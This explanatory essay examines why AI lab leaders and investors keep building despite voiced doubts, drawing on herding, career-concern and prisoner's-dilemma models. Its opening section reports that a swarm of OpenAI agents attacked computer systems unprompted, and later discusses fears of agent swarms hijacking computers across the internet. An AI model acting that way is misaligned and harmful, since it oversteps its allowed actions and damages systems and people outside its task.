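# Why leaders of AI labs and their investors act against their own risk judgments

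## Leaders and investors who voice doubts and go ahead

Some people who run or finance artificial intelligence (AI) companies continue to do so even though they say publicly that the technology could do grave harm, or that the industry may be spending too much on it. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show this, though they differ more than they first seem to.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that AI companies have to make their models more capable at a slower rate (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement) and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Anthropic was meanwhile preparing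 to sell shares to the public. It had confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and on 26 October it announced its public filing for a Nasdaq listing (Anthropic, 2026).

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. He also ruled out a public share sale in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). But OpenAI kept developing and releasing models. It had released its newest public model, Astra, little more than a week earlier, and an unreleased system had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem,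 which Altman had not expected so soon, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, said in September 2025 that it was "quite possible" that AI was a bubble, as reported by Molla in *Zuckerberg*. Meta had just committed to spending at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, which Fortune (2025) says includes data centres, new hires and other domestic operations. Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk.

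The leading AI start-ups could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out, but they have not done so.

### Financial risk and safety risk

Zuckerberg was talking about financial risk, the chance that an investment loses money, while Amodei and Altman were talking about safety risk, the chance that an AI system harms people, including people with no connection to the company that built it.

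Financial losses fall mostly on investors. If Meta overbuilds, its shareholders pay. Lenders can lose too. Zuckerberg says that in earlier building booms, in railways and in fibre for the internet, companies took on too much debt and many went out of business when demand stalled. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and had committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power, so the suppliers building those data centres depend on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn.

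Losses from AI safety failures can fall on anyone. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of the people paying for that damage would never have owned shares in an AI company. An investor who fears a bubble can sell the stock, but selling does not reduce anyone's exposure to a catastrophe.

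Reducing one of the two risks can also increase the other. A frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models) might make an accident less likely by slowing down, but that could make it harder to pay its computing bills.

### Who decides, and with whose money

Executives decide what to train, what to release and how much to build. Boards appoint and dismiss them, at least on paper. The frontier labs have unusual governance arrangements. Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that gives them lasting control, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, and OpenAI divides its governance between a non-profit and a for-profit entity. Venture investors finance companies before they are listed, and public-market investors trade the shares afterwards. Many of these investors manage money for pension savers and other clients, who may not know how much of their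 money is in AI.

At nearly every link in this chain, somebody chooses on somebody else's behalf. Economists call the decision-maker the "agent" (a term unrelated to AI agents) and the one who bears the result the "principal". The principal-agent problem is that the agent may serve her own interests wherever the principal cannot check.

Marta, a hypothetical manager of a block of flats, has to hire a roofer with the residents' money. The residents can't see how hard she searched or whether she knows anything about roofs. She wants residents of other buildings to hire her one day, so she cares how her choice will look to them. Economists call this career concerns. Her current residents decide whether to keep her by comparing her results with those of other managers on the street, using the street's average repair bill as the benchmark. This is called relative performance evaluation.

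Suppose Marta hires the same roofer as every other manager on the street. She may think his work is poor but hire him anyway, because the residents will blame her if only her roof leaks but call it bad luck if they all do. This is called reputational herding. Or she may have had a mild doubt, seen the neighbours' choices, and sensibly concluded that they knew something she didn't. When one person after another reasons like this, the result is an information cascade. Or he may be the only roofer free before winter, so that every manager picked him without considering what the others did, which economists call spurious herding.

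Marta's choice looks the same from the outside in all three cases, but she acts against her own judgment only when she follows others to protect her reputation. In the cascade, their choices have changed her mind, and in the spurious case she never disagreed. A passer-by hit by a badly laid tile would have had no say in the hiring, and the comparison of repair bills leaves that person out.

### How the copying works

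In finance the benchmark is usually a share index or a group of similar funds. Suppose AI companies make up 20 per cent of an index and a sceptical manager puts only 10 per cent of her fund into them. She is "underweight", meaning she holds less than the benchmark. If AI shares rise by half and everything else stays flat, the index gains 10 per cent and her fund gains 5. Her clients have made money, but she has trailed the index by five percentage points. If clients judge her against the index, her neutral position is to hold 20 per cent in AI companies, whatever she thinks of AI.

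Such contracts can be sensible. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001), a survey of the research, explains that an employer who can observe neither a manager's effort nor skill may do well to tie pay to a comparison with a benchmark, because this rewards effort and deters incompetent managers. But it also pushes the manager's portfolio towards the benchmark.

Reputation can have this effect even without such a contract. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model by the economists Scharfstein and Stein in which two managers decide, one after the other, on the same investment. Neither the managers nor their employers know whether each manager is able. Able managers all receive the same informative signal, while the others receive pure noise. Two managers who agree are therefore more likely to be able, and an employer who sees them make the same mistake will partly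 attribute it to a signal that happened to be wrong. Employers don't make this allowance for a manager who errs alone, so the second manager copies the first even when her own information favors the opposite decision.

An information cascade can form without an employer. In the basic version, an investment is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and investors decide in turn. Each has a private signal that is right with probability *p*, somewhat above one half, and sees earlier investors' decisions but not their signals. Angela goes first and follows her signal. If she invests, Bob can infer that her signal was good. He invests if his own signal is also good; if it is bad, the two signals cancel out and he flips a coin. If Bob invests too, Claire can infer that Angela's signal was good and that Bob's probably was, which together outweigh even a bad signal of her own. Claire therefore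 invests whatever her signal is, and so does everyone after her.

In general, a cascade starts once the investors outnumber the refusers by two, or the other way round. After that, nobody's choice reveals anything new. When *p* is 0.55, a person deciding alone is wrong 45 per cent of the time and the cascade 43.4 per cent, so a crowd of any size does barely better than one person. Cascades also break easily, because everyone in them knows how little information they rest on. The simple cascade requires a fixed price. If a share price adjusts after each purchase to reflect what the purchase reveals, that cascade never starts, though herding can still occur when traders are unsure how well informed the others are.

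*Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) treats payoff interaction, where one party's choice changes what another stands to gain, as a separate effect. The textbook case is a bank run, in which each withdrawal makes the remaining depositors more likely to lose money. Competition between AI labs looks more like a bank run than like stock-picking, since one lab's release can take customers from the others.

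### What would count as acting against one's own judgment

A risk judgment is what a person privately believes about how likely a harm or loss is and how bad it would be. To show that someone acted against theirs, an outsider would need three things:

1. evidence of what the person privately believed at the time;
2. an action that does not fit that belief;
3. no other good reason for the action.

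Evidence of private belief is scarce because outsiders mostly have public statements, which are written or spoken with an audience in mind. Amodei's stated odds of catastrophe run from 10 to 25 per cent, Shontell reports. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus Anthropic wrote for buyers of its shares six weeks after the essay mentioned risks to humanity's survival only briefly and played them down a good deal. It is hard to say which text is closer to what Anthropic's executives think in private. Some critics suspect the warnings instead. When Amodei set out proposals for legislation on 30 November, the White House adviser David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and start-ups can't, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). If Sacks is right, the warnings would help Anthropic's business whether or not Amodei believed them.

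Investors' beliefs also change. According to TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble*, the hedge-fund founder called AI garbage early in 2026, was depressed in May by how much it could do, and said in October that investors were "almost certainly" in a bubble. What an investor said in January is therefore poor evidence of what he believed when he made a trade in October. Griffin also did not say what his funds held, so his October remark doesn't show whether he had bought or sold AI shares.

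Even when a person's belief and action are both on record, they often concern different things. Altman said on 1 September 2026 that he was worried about the world's plans for building computing capacity but not about OpenAI's (quoted in Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*). That may be self-serving, but it isn't inconsistent. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, the early-stage investor Cahn (2026) calls the boom in capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) unsustainable but remains enthusiastic about AI itself. An investor can back a young software company without paying for a data centre.

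Anthropic comes closest to a real mismatch between stated doubts and plans. Amodei writes in his essay that the industry must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". In the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, the company makes self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals without it. Still, Amodei never proposed a halt. He wrote that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whatever its rivals did.

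Leaders who voice doubts can nearly always find a good reason to go ahead. Zuckerberg compares the possible losses. Suppose a wasted build-out costs Meta $200 billion, and there is only a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans) arrives early enough to justify it. The expected waste is 0.9 × $200 billion, or $180 billion. Spending still makes sense if missing out would cost Meta more than $1.8 trillion, because a tenth of that is also $180 billion. In this invented example, a person can consistently believe the money will probably be wasted and still spend it. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes a similar argument when he says that underinvesting is a far greater risk for his company than overinvesting. This calculation counts only the company's own gains and losses, so it justifies taking a financial risk but doesn't settle whether the company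 should impose a safety risk on others.

The motives behind cautious actions are just as hard to judge. Altman cited safety when he put off OpenAI's share sale, and he may well have meant it. But Ma notes that OpenAI had already been leaning towards a delay in June, when markets were volatile and SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply soon after their debut.

Motives are hard to identify even with larger data sets. Bikhchandani and Sharma conclude that records of holdings and prices can show managers trading in the same direction, and that researchers can try to subtract the effect of public news, but that the motive for a trade is difficult or impossible to recover without data on what the traders expected. Surveys of fund managers supply some of that data, but nothing comparable exists for the handful of people who run frontier labs.

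Three explanations for this behaviour differ on whether leaders and investors are acting against their own judgment. If boards, clients and future employers judge them against their peers, going along may be safer for them than holding back, and they really are acting against their own judgment. If slowing down alone would achieve little because rivals would continue, they have a good reason to go ahead even if their fear is sincere. If their doubts are weaker than they sound, their actions conflict little with their beliefs.

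## First explanation: being judged against peers

According to the first explanation, managers and executives go ahead, whatever they privately think of the odds, because missing a boom that their peers joined would hurt them more than failing alongside those peers. They may judge the odds accurately and respond sensibly to one another, and still put money into projects they doubt, without anyone being foolish or dishonest. If this explanation is right, better information about the risks would change little, since the managers already have it and act against it.

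### Copying in order to look able

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) called the copying in their two-manager model inefficient for society but rational for a manager who worries about her reputation in the job market.

Ruth and Omar manage money for different employers, and each must decide whether to make the same investment, which is equally likely to turn out good or bad. Half of all managers are able, but nobody knows which half, including the managers. Able managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The others receive noise, which is no better than a coin toss. Ruth decides first, and Omar sees her choice but not her signal. Ruth and Omar care only about their employers' opinions of them, which the employers revise once the result is known.

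Ruth's signal is right 65 per cent of the time, the average of 80 per cent if she is able and 50 per cent if she isn't. Employers will put the chance that she is able at 62 per cent if her choice proves right and at 29 per cent if it proves wrong, so she does best by following her signal.

Suppose Ruth invests, so everyone learns that her signal was good, and employers expect Omar to follow his own signal. Their opinion of him will then depend on whether he was right and whether he agreed with Ruth. The table gives the probability they assign to his being able.

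| | The investment turns out good | The investment turns out bad |
|---|---|---|
| Omar invests, as Ruth did | 0.65 (right together) | 0.46 (wrong together) |
| Omar declines | 0.13 (wrong alone) | 0.53 (right alone) |

The 0.13 is calculated from four equally likely pairings. If Ruth and Omar are both able, they saw the same signal and can't have disagreed. If only Ruth is able, the chance that she saw a good signal and he saw a bad one is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If only Omar is able, it is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. If neither is able, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Omar is able in only one of the three cases where they can disagree, so the chance that he is able given these signals is 0.1 divided by the total of 0.75, or 0.13. The other three entries are calculated the same way.

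Omar's starting 0.5 barely falls if he is wrong along with others, which leaves him nearly as well off as if he had been right alone. He does far worse if he is the only one who is wrong.

If Omar's signal is bad, it cancels out Ruth's good one, and he again thinks the investment has an even chance of being good. His expected reputation is about 0.56 if he invests (the average of 0.65 and 0.46) and one third if he declines (the average of 0.13 and 0.53), so he invests. Declining would be better for his reputation only if he were almost 88 per cent sure that the investment was bad, and he is only 50 per cent sure. The threshold is this high because being right alone instead of wrong with Ruth would raise his reputation by just 0.07, while being wrong alone instead of right with her would lower it by 0.52.

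So the employers are wrong to expect Omar to follow his own signal, because that expectation leads him not to. In an equilibrium, everyone's expectations about everyone else are correct and nobody wants to change course, so there is no equilibrium in which both managers follow their own signals.

Bikhchandani and Sharma describe an equilibrium in which Ruth follows her signal and Omar copies her regardless of his own. Employers who understand this learn nothing about Omar from his choice, so they still put the chance that he is able at one half. Conformity, in the paper's phrase, "preserves the fog" around his ability. Agreeing with Ruth no longer improves his reputation, but dissenting would still hurt it. If she invested and he did not, employers would infer that he had seen a bad signal where she had seen a good one. Two able managers never see different signals, so three pairings would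 remain, all equally likely until the result comes in, and Omar is able in only one of them. The estimated chance that he is able would therefore fall to one third on average.

Suppose the investment gains £100 million if it turns out good and loses £150 million if it turns out bad. On Ruth's signal alone, it has a 65 per cent chance of success and an expected gain of £12.5 million, so she is right to invest. Omar, who knows both signals, expects to lose £25 million of his employer's money and invests anyway. He is acting against his own risk judgment in the full sense. If another 98 managers decide after Omar, they all copy Ruth too. The industry then relies on her signal alone, which is right 65 per cent of the time, although pooling all hundred managers' signals would give the right answer about 80 per cent of the time.

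The model assumes that the price of the investment stays fixed however many people buy, so it fits a company deciding whether to build a data centre better than a fund buying listed shares, which become more expensive as more people buy them. Bikhchandani and Sharma say it isn't clear how far moving prices would reduce the waste.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Scharfstein and Stein wrote that their results on herding would fail if able managers made independent errors instead of sharing a signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a 2000 comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this holds only in a special case. With independent signals, employers judge Omar purely on whether he was right. Because the example started at exactly 50 per cent, conflicting signals leave him thinking the odds are even, so he is indifferent between copying Ruth and dissenting.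 If everyone had begun by thinking that the investment was 60 per cent likely to be good, two conflicting signals would leave Omar at 60 per cent, and he would copy Ruth because investing was more likely to be right. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that in a long enough line of managers with independent signals, herding is certain to start whatever the opening odds.

They count this as a strength of the theory, since herding requires fewer conditions than the theory's inventors thought. But it changes why Omar copies others. He is backing the likelier outcome, as a person in an information cascade does, rather than hiding in a crowd. He now fails his clients because his reputation depends on how often he is right, while their wealth depends on how much he makes. With a 60 per cent chance of gaining £100 million and a 40 per cent chance of losing £160 million, the investment loses £4 million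 on average, but Omar still makes it because he will probably be right.

The assumption that managers know nothing about their own ability matters more. Managers with good private reasons to trust their own judgment also have a reason to dissent, since confident dissent is itself a sign of ability. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version of the model, some managers have encouraging private evidence about themselves. With the numbers used for Ruth and Omar, herding survives only while that evidence puts a manager's chance of being able below two thirds. With independent signals it would break down at about 55 per cent, so between the two figures herding depends on the chance to share the blame. The equilibrium that replaces herding isn't ideal either, because some of the less promising managers contradict their predecessors just to look sure of themselves, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding".

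### Who dares to differ

In *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, Zwiebel (1995) asked which managers would adopt a new method that is clearly better than the industry standard. He found that most would not, and that the exceptions were the most and least able managers.

Suppose a board dismisses any executive who scores below 40. It can score users of the standard method accurately by comparing them with each other and subtracting the luck they had in common. A new method adds 5 points on average, but only one executive uses it, so the board can't separate her luck from her skill, and the score it gives her is equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low. An executive whose true score is 50 is safe with the standard method. With the new one she scores 75 or 35, so she has an even chance of losing her job. An executive at 70 would score 95 or 55 and keep her job either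 way. An executive at 30 is certain to be dismissed under the standard method, but with the new one she would score 55 or 15, which gives her an even chance of staying.

The model in Yan's *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (2025) also predicts that people with high reputations are freer to deviate from their peers, because they have more confidence in their own information and suffer less if things go badly. Yan compared award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability, and the overall results were consistent with this.

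These findings make it harder to explain the behaviour of lab leaders this way. Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg are among the most celebrated executives, and they probably don't doubt their own ability. Their reputations give them as much room as anyone to act differently from their peers, though who can dismiss them is a separate question. The theory fits a salaried fund manager in the middle of the rankings much better. It may still affect the founders indirectly, because they depend on investors and suppliers whose own managers can't risk looking wrong alone.

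### When pay depends on peers

Managers' reputations depend on opinion, but many investment contracts specify a benchmark for their returns. Suppose AI stocks make up 35 per cent of the benchmark and a sceptical manager holds 25 per cent. If everything else stays flat, she falls 3 points behind when AI stocks rise by 30 per cent and ends up 3 points ahead when they drop by 30 per cent. A manager who cared only about her average return and thought the drop more likely would still hold a smaller share in AI stocks than the benchmark does.

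Most people care about risk as well as average returns. Owning fewer AI shares than the benchmark would lower a fund manager's risk if her pay depended on her fund's own return, but it raises her risk when her pay depends on the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's.

The gamble gets worse the longer the rise lasts. Suppose AI stocks rise by 30 per cent a year for three years, while she and the benchmark both keep their original holdings. She trails by 3 points of the original investment after one year, 7 after two and 12 after three. If the stocks then fall back to their starting price, she only draws level, even though she was right that the rise wouldn't last. By then, her clients have received three annual reports showing that she was behind the index.

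Some contracts of this kind can instead encourage managers to deviate from the benchmark, such as those with a performance fee for beating it. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers* (Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino, 2025) found that stronger direct incentives lead mutual funds to take more risk relative to the benchmark.

#### Why comparing people can be efficient

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the case for relative performance evaluation in 1982. A chief executive's results depend partly on her effort, which shareholders can't see, and partly on conditions that affect her whole industry. Paying her for results encourages effort but also exposes her to luck, so she will want extra pay for the risk. If her rivals faced the same conditions, subtracting their results from hers removes much of the luck but keeps the effect of her effort, and shareholders get the same work for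 less pay.

Economists disagree about how widely this defence applies. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe work by Admati and Pfleiderer in which a fund manager can choose among several risky assets instead of one. In that setting, the usual benchmark contracts were inefficient. They were also poor at motivating effort and keeping out incompetent managers, the two purposes normally cited to justify them.

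#### How the comparison rewards taking the same risk

In Holmström's version the executive can't choose what sort of luck she is exposed to, but in *Incentive Pay and Systemic Risk* (Albuquerque, Cabral and Guedes, 2018) she can. The model has two firms. Each can invest in a project of its own or in a type of project also open to its rival, and returns on the shared type tend to rise and fall together. Both types have the same average return and the same risk. An executive's pay rises with her own firm's return and falls with the rival's.

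Without the deduction for the rival's return, she would split the money equally, because that spreads the risk best. The deduction makes her lean towards the shared type of project, because a good year for it raises the rival's return and cuts her pay, and investing in it herself helps protect her against that loss. The more the rival invests in it, the more she wants to invest, and the rival's executive reasons the same way about her.

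Their equations show how large the effect can be. If the two firms' returns on the shared type of project have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean that they always move together, shareholders choose contracts that deduct about 65 pence from an executive's pay for the rival's success for every pound they add for the same success at her own firm. Each executive then puts about 68 per cent of her firm's money into the shared type. For a given link between pay and the firm's own results, the variance of her pay (how widely it swings) is about 35 per cent lower than it would be without the comparison. The variance of the two firms' combined returns, before pay, is about 32 per cent higher, so the industry is more likely to fail all at once even though the executives' own pay is safer.

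Shareholders in the model go along with this because they don't mind risk and can pay an executive less if the pay is steadier. The bias shrinks if shareholders do mind risk, or if effort counts for more in a firm's own project than in the shared type, but it disappears only if those differences are large. Borrowing makes the bias worse, as does common ownership, where the same investors hold shares in both firms, as big funds do with most listed technology companies.

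The counterpart in AI would be a company that has to choose between its own unusual research direction and the computing build-out that its rivals are all paying for. Evidence for the mechanism comes from finance. *Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk* found that the wider the gap between what an American financial institution's chief executive earned and could earn elsewhere in the industry, the more closely the institution's shares moved with the rest of the industry. Such correlated activities accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the effect of these pay incentives on systemic risk. Banks have bailouts and capital rules that AI companies lack, so the size of the effect may differ in AI.

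### Technology booms without a boss

People also compare themselves with their peers when no employer or client is judging them. *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) models investors who put their own money into a risky new technology. They are rational and dislike risk, yet they overinvest, possibly so heavily that they should expect to lose money on average.

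Investors join bad bets that their peers are making because some of what they will want to buy later is scarce, and its price depends on how rich everyone else is. As DeMarzo put it, "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich." Rigoglioso (2007), who interviewed two of the economists for Stanford's business school, gives housing and daycare as examples of these scarce goods. Suppose a bet costs £100 and has a one-in-eight chance of paying £700. It returns £87.50 on average, so it is a bad bet. But if everyone else in town takes it and it pays off, a household that stayed out can no longer afford to live there. If the household joins and the bet fails, its neighbours are poorer too, and house prices fall with their incomes.

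In the model, investors overinvest more when the technology is riskier, which may be why booms so often form around new technologies. *Relative Wealth Concerns and Financial Bubbles* (2008), by the same three economists, finds that investors can herd into risky securities even though the bubble will probably burst. Rigoglioso's example is the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, one of the building booms that Zuckerberg compares with AI. Telecommunications companies laid far more cable than anyone needed, and by 2003 fibre networks had lost more than 90 per cent of their peak value.

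An investor of this kind can call AI a bubble and buy AI shares without acting against her own judgment in the way Omar does. AI might make the motive unusually strong, because someone who expects it to make its owners very rich and push down her own wages has more reason than most to want a share of it, even at a poor price.

### How index investors make building cheaper

The comparison can affect what companies build as well as who buys what. In *The benchmark inclusion subsidy* (2021), Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues start from the fund manager who has to hold about 35 per cent in AI stocks to stay level with her benchmark. She needs those shares whether or not she likes them, so her demand barely responds to their price or risk.

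This affects which projects companies approve. When a firm takes on a risky project, investors normally mark its shares down somewhat for the extra uncertainty. If the firm belongs to the benchmark index, the markdown is smaller, because many of its investors will hold the shares anyway. In an invented example, a data centre costs $8 billion to build and will bring in $10 billion on average, with a wide spread of possible outcomes. Investors in a firm outside the index subtract $3 billion for the risk, which leaves a value of $7 billion, so the firm doesn't build. Investors in an identical firm inside the index subtract $1.5 billion, which leaves $8.5 billion, so that firm builds. The economists add in a VoxEU column that the subsidy applies only to risk, so both firms would put the same value on a project with a guaranteed return.

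Kashyap and colleagues find the same gap in the value of mergers, spin-offs and share listings. Meta and Alphabet are already in the main indexes, and a lab that goes public and joins one should also find its risky projects cheaper to finance. A sceptical fund manager who holds these companies at their benchmark weight to protect herself is therefore helping to finance a build-out she thinks is excessive. The share price doesn't reflect her doubts, so a company's directors won't see them when they look there.

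### What changes when the risk is to safety

These theories are about money, and they need some adjusting before they can say anything about safety risk. The biggest change concerns catastrophes.

Suppose now that Omar's investment is a new kind of AI model that every lab is building. Add a third possible outcome, with probability *q*, in which the technology kills everyone, including Omar and the people who judge him. His reputation is then worth nothing, because nobody is left to think well of him. Assume for the moment that his own decision doesn't affect *q*. His expected reputation is (1 − *q*) × ½ if he copies the others and (1 − *q*) × ⅓ if he holds back. Because both are multiplied by (1 − *q*), copying gives him 1.5 times the expected reputation of holding back, whether *q* is 1 per cent or 25 per cent, the top of the range that Amodei has given for a catastrophe.

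Omar may still go ahead even if his decision affects the risk. Suppose that holding back would remove the whole of a 25 per cent risk. Copying then gives him 0.75 × ½, or 0.375, while holding back gives him a certain ⅓, or 0.333, so he still copies if he considers only his reputation. For him to hold back on those grounds, the risk would have to be greater than one in three, and his restraint would have to remove all of it.

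No one cares only about reputation. Lab leaders presumably want themselves and their families to live, and many care about strangers too. But these motives must supply nearly all the reason for caution, because career concerns add almost none, however high the risk. Keeping up still helps a leader's career in every future where nothing goes wrong. A leader can therefore be sincerely frightened and still mostly feel the pressure to keep pace from day to day.

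Smaller disasters leave plenty of people to assign blame. One example is Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents will hijack computers across the internet. If investigators trace the swarm to one lab, that lab is wrong alone, which is the worst cell in Omar's table, so every lab has a strong reason to be no more careless than its rivals. If the harm grows out of something that all the labs do, they are wrong together and each can point to the others. Peer comparison should therefore push labs towards similar precautions and offer little reward to a lab that goes well beyond them.

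Holding back on safety grounds also earns less credit than holding back on financial ones. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, everyone eventually sees how an investment turned out, even if a particular manager avoided it, so a lone sceptic can hope to be proved right. A lab that shelves a dangerous AI system may never be proved right, because nobody finds out what the system would have done. If rivals release something similar without trouble, the cautious lab looks timid, and it looks wise only if a rival's system does visible damage.

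The odds also count against a leader who holds back. Suppose a release has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. In 95 cases out of 100, people who judge leaders by how often they turn out to be right will favour the one who releases it, however large the accident might have been. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version of the model, Omar's interests diverged from his clients' in the same way, but here the people who bear the loss never hired the leader.

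The same mathematics can lead to caution as well as recklessness. If Ruth had declined the investment, Omar would have declined too, even with a good signal, and would have invested only if he were almost 88 per cent sure of success. A few early refusals by respected people could in principle lead others to refuse. If customers, staff and investors also ranked labs on accidents and candour as closely as they rank them on capability, a lab that cut corners would stand out from its peers.

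Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, whatever Anthropic's rivals do, is a small test of this. Rivals will have a reputational reason to match it only if the people whose opinion they value notice and care. Anyone can now see how capable a model is soon after its release, but it is hard for outsiders to see how careful a lab is, because caution mainly prevents accidents and a lab can also avoid accidents by luck.

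## Second explanation: slowing down alone does not help

A leader who doesn't care about her reputation may still build a technology that frightens her, because she expects her rivals to build it anyway. She thinks that if her lab stopped, the world would face much the same danger and she would lose her say in how people handle it. People who hold this view see no contradiction between warning about AI and building it, because they are warning about what the whole industry is doing, and they think their own company could change little of that by stopping.

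Many people inside the labs believe that slowing down alone does not help. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from easing off. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a joint one. In Fudan University's summary, the reason was that the lab would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Anthropic also said at the time that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

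### The case for taking part

Amodei's September essay describes two ways a company can go wrong. It can refuse to build AI, which deprives people of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, or it can recklessly build AI too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) returns to the older question of whether to work on AI at all. Amodei argues there that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their systems and whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong. The odds are therefore not fixed like those of a dice throw, and a careful company can lower the danger by taking part.

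Anthropic can also influence its rivals, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy the safety techniques it publishes, and they have to match its good practices if those practices attract staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This anecdote doesn't measure how much safer their systems became. Amodei also concedes that a leading company has more influence on others' practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

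According to the September essay, Anthropic could admit outside evaluators by itself, but limiting the pace of progress would require the other companies' cooperation, and some agreements between them need government support for legal reasons. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. It would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

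Amodei still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Someone who relied only on "rivals will build it anyway" would have no reason to make that promise. His argument also depends on Anthropic being able to build AI safely.

### Two labs that would both rather wait

Suppose two labs have each finished a new AI system and must decide whether to release it without knowing the other's choice. If either lab releases, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each lab 200. A second release adds no danger. If there is no disaster, a lab that releases alone earns 100, two labs that both release earn 50 each, and a lab that waits while its rival releases earns nothing. If both wait, each safely earns 40. The table gives one lab's expected earnings.

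| | The rival releases | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| The lab releases | 25 | 70 |
| The lab waits | −20 | 40 |

The 25 is 0.9 × 50 minus 0.1 × 200, and the other figures are calculated the same way. Each lab does better by releasing whatever its rival does, by 45 if the rival releases and by 30 if it waits. So both labs release and get 25, although each would get 40 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither leader has misjudged the danger, and the result would be the same even if neither had a career to protect or pay that depended on the other's results.

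More fear can change which choice is best for each lab. If each lab would lose 600 in the disaster, a lab whose rival waits does better to wait too, earning 40 instead of the 30 it would earn by releasing. If the rival releases, the lab still does better to release, because it loses 15 instead of 60. Each lab will now wait if it trusts the other to do the same, so the leaders' problem is mostly one of trust.

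The choice also depends on whether the second release adds danger. Suppose the two systems have unrelated flaws, so that a second release raises the risk of disaster from 10 to 19 per cent. If a disaster means a loss of 600, a lab whose rival has released now expects to lose about 74 by joining in and 60 by staying out. It should wait whatever the rival does. A leader who thinks a disaster could kill everyone therefore can't justify going ahead just by citing her rivals. She also has to believe that her own system adds almost nothing to the danger, or that her presence makes the others safer.

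Amodei's Race to the Top would work by changing the payoffs. In the original table, waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did only if customers, recruits and governments added more than 45 to the payoff of a lab that waits.

The table leaves out everyone outside the two labs. If waiting together earned each lab 20 instead of 40, the labs would agree to release, and outsiders would still face the 10 per cent risk. An agreement between labs protects outsiders only as far as the labs' own losses give them a reason to be careful.

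### When companies race and when they wait too long

Real companies can learn from a release, their own or a rival's. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes this learning in a game with two companies and two periods. Each company's system may be unsafe, and if one is, the other is more likely to be, because the companies build in similar ways. A company that releases in the first period finds out whether its system is safe and can withdraw it without further harm if it isn't. A company that waits can run model tests, which never flag a safe system but may miss a flaw. Releasing first brings a larger share of the market later. Most of the analysis assumes that an untested release loses money on average in its first period, which gives companies a reason to wait.

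The next table applies their formulas to two companies whose systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60 per cent chance that they are unsafe. A company selling alone earns 100 a period if its system is safe and loses 100 if it is unsafe. If both companies sell, they split the profit or the loss. In the left column, model tests catch every flaw, and a company that sells early keeps 90 per cent of the market when its rival follows. In the right column, the tests catch three quarters of flaws, and the early company keeps 60 per cent.

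| One company's expected earnings | Perfect tests, big head start | Weaker tests, small head start |
|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 10 | 10 |
| Both wait | 20 | 7 |
| It releases early, the rival waits | 16 | 4 |
| It waits, the rival releases early | 4 | 16 |

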